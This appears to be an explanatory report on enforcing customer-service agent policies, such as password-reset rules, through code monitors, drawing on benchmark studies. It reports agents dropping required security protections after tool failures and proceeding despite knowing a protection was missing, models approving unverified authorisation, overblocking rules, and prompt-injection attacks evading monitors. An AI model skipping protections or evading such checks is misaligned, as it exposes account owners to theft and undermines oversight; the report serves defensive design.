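Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. Agent-C's rules for the τ-bench shop could use 11 functions that look up stored facts, and a company would have to write its own versions for its database. ContrAgent ran 38 to 65 contracts at a time on SOPBench. PolicyGuide's graphs had 104 to 158 steps and branches, and the researchers checked each graph against the policy by hand. Language models can draft much of this, but a person who knows the policy still has to review it.

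Companies don't need to encode every rule. All three τ²-Bench policies forbid the agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs and found that Claude 3.7 broke this rule in at least 97% of those with the right result. Strict enforcement would have interrupted nearly all of those conversations without protecting anyone's account. The reset rule protects an account from theft and needs only one check, so it makes sense to encode rules like it first.

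### Duties that never reach a tool call

Code that checks tool calls can't enforce requirements that concern only what the agent says to the customer. According to Kang and colleagues, 13 of the shop's 28 requirements depend entirely on the conversation. These include refusing requests about another customer, reminding the customer to list every item before a one-time exchange, and not making up information.

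Code can enforce some of these duties indirectly by blocking a later tool call. Agent-C enforces customer confirmation this way, but it relies on the model to record the customer's answer correctly. ContrAgent can require a certain tool call as the agent's next action and block everything else until the agent makes it. If the duty has no deadline, ContrAgent can only remind the agent at the end of the conversation and record a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

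Other duties have no later tool call that code could block. For example, after restoring a suspended phone line, the agent must tell the customer to restart her phone. The stored data are already correct by then, so if the agent forgets, her phone may not work and the record will show no problem. CXBench's comparison of two ways to submit a request also suggests that code has limits, since the agent made about as many other mistakes whether or not software controlled the last step.

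An attacker may also need no tool call. Xiao and colleagues found that 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent failed to stop involved no harmful call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others achieved their purpose through the agent's reply. A customer agent that reads out an order to the wrong person also does harm through its reply, but it first has to fetch the order with a tool, and a company can add an ownership check at that step.

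## What can still go wrong when the rule is enforced in code?

A monitor can stop every violation of its rule and still let a thief take over an account. The rule's conditions may not mean what the company thinks, or the request may be handled by a part of the system where the monitor doesn't run.

### When "verified" means too little

The reset rule allows a link only to an address that the authenticated owner has established by returning a code. Suppose a programmer leaves out the check that the owner returned it. The company's software marks an address as "verified" when anyone returns the code sent to it, and the monitor permits a reset link to any verified address on the account. This mistake is easy to make because many sites already store a "verified" mark from sign-up, when a new account usually has no earlier owner to protect.

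Here is the second run from the running example, with a confirmation code added:

| Step | The full rule | The shortened rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person reports a lost mailbox, names an account and gives a new address. | Not established | Not verified |
| 2. The agent changes the address on the account. | Not established | Not verified |
| 3. The software sends a code to the new address, and the person returns it. | Not established, because nobody has authenticated as the owner | Verified |
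| 4. The agent requests a reset link. | No change | No change |
| 5. The system is about to send the link to the new address. | The monitor blocks it | The monitor permits it |

Neither monitor has malfunctioned. The one with the shortened rule may even meet all of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but it would have allowed the sequence in the hackers' Instagram video, where the new address received a code before the password reset.

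An owner who had lost access to her mailbox would produce the same trace as the thief. A rule based only on these five events can't distinguish the two, so the monitor also needs a record of how the person showed that she owned the account. The software should therefore store "someone returned the code" and "the owner authenticated" as separate facts.

### From a written policy to a formal rule

A programmer or language model can also make mistakes when turning the written policy into formal rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translator can omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the policy doesn't support. The monitor enforces the formal rules as written and can't detect where they differ from what the company meant.

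Kamath and colleagues tested whether a model could write the rules for Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the τ-bench shop's policy into rules, and an agent based on Qwen3-8B did the ordinary shop tasks under those rules. It followed the rules in 100% of cases and succeeded in 42.11%, the same rates as with rules written by people. However, the model's rules were longer. Its rule for looking up a customer's details also set conditions for cancelling and changing orders, which the rules for other tools already covered.

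This is encouraging, but the test used one model, one policy and mostly cooperative customers. A condition left out of the translated rules matters only when someone attempts what it should forbid. Kamath and colleagues report no results for the translated rules on their adversarial tasks.

Models can now easily write rules that run. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies into rules that software can enforce at the operating-system level. All compiled by the second attempt, and the whole job took 34 minutes. About 28% included a condition on earlier events. But a rule compiles if it follows the grammar of the rule language, whether or not it matches the policy.

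Rules written by a model seem to leave out things they should cover more often than they include things they shouldn't, at least in one test. *NOMOS* describes an AgentSpec test in which a model wrote rules for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. This means, roughly, that they were nearly always right about what they covered but missed about 29% of what they should have covered.

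Some faulty rules forbid what the policy requires. A phone company's policy required its agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model in NOMOS turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule used a real tool and a real condition, so checking it against the list of tools did not reveal the error.

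The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, so they kept it there. Replaying conversations is a good way to find rules that block too much, but it is much less useful for finding rules that permit too much, because honest customers rarely attempt the forbidden step.

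More capable models make such mistakes too. In the same study, a leading model proposed 91 rules. Six of them depended on information that the tool call didn't contain, and another would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

The form of a rule also determines what happens when information is missing. In NOMOS, if the software has no record of whether a condition is met, a requirement blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through. "Send the link only if the address is established" is therefore safer than "Don't send the link if the address is unconfirmed".

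In AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat, for example, one prohibition depended on a detail that certain tool calls never contained. It therefore never applied to those calls, and attacks got a harmful call through in 15 of 105 combinations of task and attack. Replacing the prohibition with a broader condition stopped all 15, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Who checks the translation?

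One way to find a rule with the wrong meaning is to turn the formal rule back into ordinary language and have a model compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests this on 120 rules deliberately made too broad, such as a rule that covers a patient's whole record when the policy mentions only one item. The comparison found 109 of them and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct rules. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, especially where the original sentence is ambiguous.

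*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) lists ambiguity among the limitations of its translation system. It also acknowledges that a compact rule language may not capture conditions about time, which many workflow rules contain. It concludes that people still need to oversee the translation when the stakes are high.

Most systems in this field involve people. Palumbo and colleagues combine manual review with checks that each requirement has a matching rule. In Winston and colleagues' system, people guide the translation. NOMOS automates most of its checks, but a person must first define the conditions that rules may use (34 for three businesses).

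| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the rule | Errors of grammar | Errors of meaning |
| Comparing the rule with the list of tools | Rules that could never work | Workable rules with the wrong meaning |
| Replaying past conversations | Rules that refuse legitimate requests | Rules that permit too much |
| Translating the rule back | Differences from the written policy | Errors in the policy itself |
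| Review by someone who knows the process | Errors in the rule or the policy | Conditions that look right, such as "verified" |

The shortened reset rule would probably pass the first four checks. It compiles, works with the tools, refuses few honest customers, and faithfully translates a policy that allows sending links only to "verified" addresses. To find the fault, a reviewer has to ask how an address becomes verified, and ideally compare the answer with an outside standard such as NIST's recovery rules.

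### Routes the monitor doesn't cover

A correct rule protects accounts only where the software applies it. Meta blamed the Instagram thefts on "a separate code path", and programmers can also implement a sound design badly, as the TLS flaws showed. A monitor around a customer agent's tool calls doesn't cover the company's website, its staff screens or an older recovery form that is still active, so the reset check belongs in the system that sends the reset links.

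These other routes can also interfere with a check on the agent. Agent-C's guarantee holds only if no other process changes the tools' data while it is checking a call, but a company's website and staff screens write to the same customer database. Suppose the monitor looks up the account's address, finds that the owner has established it, and permits the link. If another program replaces the address before the back end reads it, the link goes to an address that nobody checked. The back end can prevent this by checking the exact address it is about to use and sending the link only there.

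### When a security step fails

An agent may also bypass a protection on its own. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied what agents do when a security service stops working. They ran seven models on 12 tasks, which involved editing files, uploading documents and querying databases. Each task required a protection first, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. The researchers made some of the tools fail.

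Agents dropped the protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when the failure was targeted at the protection step, and in 9 of 247 runs when it came at a random point. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a test that checked only the result would have passed those runs.

Even without an induced failure, 84 of 251 runs (33.5%) lacked a required protection. The models differed widely. In runs with targeted failures, GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36.

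In a second experiment with four models, some agents could check a signed record of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, an agent learned from a genuine record that the protection was not in place and went ahead anyway.

None of these were customer service tasks, and the models were not the strongest available in late 2026, so the rates may not apply to a current customer agent. But account recovery gives an agent similar reasons to break a rule. If the service that sends confirmation codes is down, the agent may try to help a stranded customer by changing her address without a code.

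Ma and colleagues propose ARGUS, a system that attaches each requirement to the effect of an action instead of to a particular tool or sequence. An agent may switch scanners, for example, but it can't upload a file until a valid scan covers that version of the file and that destination. In a separate test of 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred in the third of runs without enforcement. A working check should achieve this, but ARGUS protects only the operations that programmers have registered with it.

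ARGUS also has to handle permissions that change after an agent makes a plan. In scripted tests, permissions expired or were withdrawn or altered between the plan and the action. A version that relied on the earlier permission rejected none of 112 such actions, while a version that checked again just before each action rejected all of them.

The reset check should refuse to send a link if the record of established addresses is unavailable. Programmers, like the agents, have to resist the temptation to let requests through when a lookup takes too long. Doing so spares customers a delay, but it means the rule isn't enforced during an outage.

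### Claims that lose their label

In some services, one model talks to the customer, another summarises the case and a third decides whether to approve an action. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when the note passed between these models omits the fact that a claim is unverified.

Hu wrote 40 requests that a model should approve only with verified authorisation. One was to reset a locked-out user's password and send a link to the registered email address. Each request came with a note claiming that someone had authorised it. The note marked this claim as unverified, gave no status, or marked it as verified. The table shows how often four of the 11 models approved:

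| Model | Marked "unverified" | No status | Marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |

These models treated a claim with no status almost the same as a verified one. Several other models approved most requests even when the note included the warning.

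The warning can disappear without any attacker. Models that summarised a note lost the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of cases, and models that shortened notes for storage lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. After both steps, three approving models accepted 57% to 81% of the risky requests. A better summariser kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but two approving models still accepted 43% and 48% of the risky requests. In some of those summaries, the warning had moved to the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

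Hu then told the approving models to accept only verified authorisation. The instruction removed the effect of the missing label in two models but increased it in a third. A fourth began to refuse many legitimate requests.

Most of these models are small or old, and stronger ones may handle the notes better. Hu recommends that the system store the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, and that the approving component read it directly. Salesforce's product, for example, keeps its "Verified" variable outside the conversation. The recommendation is sensible for any model, because it is simple and doesn't depend on careful reading, but Hu did not build or test a complete system that follows it.

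Structured data helps only if ordinary code sets the value after a real check. If a model sets "verified" to true by relying on a mistaken summary, the monitor will enforce the rule using the wrong value. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that attackers can evade a state machine when the model decides whether its conditions are met.

### What official bodies advise

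Official advice on AI agents deals mainly with access rights. The most detailed example is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published on 1 May 2026 with agencies from Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States. The copy on the Australian agency's website (ASD's ACSC) recommends giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and rechecking its authorisation for every request.

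In one scenario in the guidance, a customer support agent looks up accounts using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over an add-on component can then use the agent to reach sensitive account functions. Checking each request again would help here. It would not necessarily stop the theft in the running example, where the agent has permission for every step but takes the steps in the wrong order.

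A few of the recommendations affect the order of steps. The agencies advise developers to define "explicit control flows" and to require human approval before high-impact actions. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. The reset rule would fit under this advice. But the guidance doesn't explain how to specify which step must come before another, or what evidence a step such as "verify the customer" must produce.

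The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out using an agent for account recovery.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends isolating higher-risk agents, limiting their credentials, monitoring them and being able to stop them immediately. It also warns organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. A summary by the accountancy body ICAEW, *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, adds threat modelling (working out in advance what could go wrong) and careful prompting. Neither summary mentions rules about the order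 of steps. The advice is interim while the NCSC prepares formal guidance.

### Owners who have lost their email

The reset rule can lock out an owner who has lost her only mailbox. She has no established address that she can read, so the monitor will block every link that could help her. The lockout may be permanent if the company offers no other way to recover the account.

The rule restricts where a reset link may go but doesn't forbid other kinds of recovery. NIST's methods include a saved recovery code and a code sent to a trusted contact, both of which work without the lost mailbox. Suppose the owner saved a recovery code when she opened the account. She enters it, and ordinary software checks it and records that she has authenticated. She then adds her new address and enters the code sent there. This time the automaton moves to "established", and the system may send a reset link to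 the new address. A thief who lacks the recovery code can't get past the first step.

The agent can help by explaining these options instead of only reporting a refusal. Ma and colleagues gave agents the same tools and compared a check that only blocked unsafe actions with one that also guided the agent towards a safe alternative. When the main security service failed, DeepSeek Flash safely completed 28 of 36 tasks with blocking alone and all 35 with guidance. GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, although that gain is less certain. Neither check allowed a loss of protection.

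Some account owners will have no saved code, no second address and no trusted contact. The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which makes sense here, but staff need evidence too. If the company never checked the customer's identity, they may have little to check her claim against. A more lenient rule would let her back in, but it would also let in anyone who told a similar story.

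How much of this risk to accept depends on the account. A shop customer who has to open a new account loses little more than her order history. An owner locked out of years of private messages suffers a serious loss, but the company can still correct a wrongful refusal if she later finds better proof. It can't take the messages back after giving a stranger access. The company can best prevent these cases by asking customers to save a recovery code or add a second address while they can still log in.
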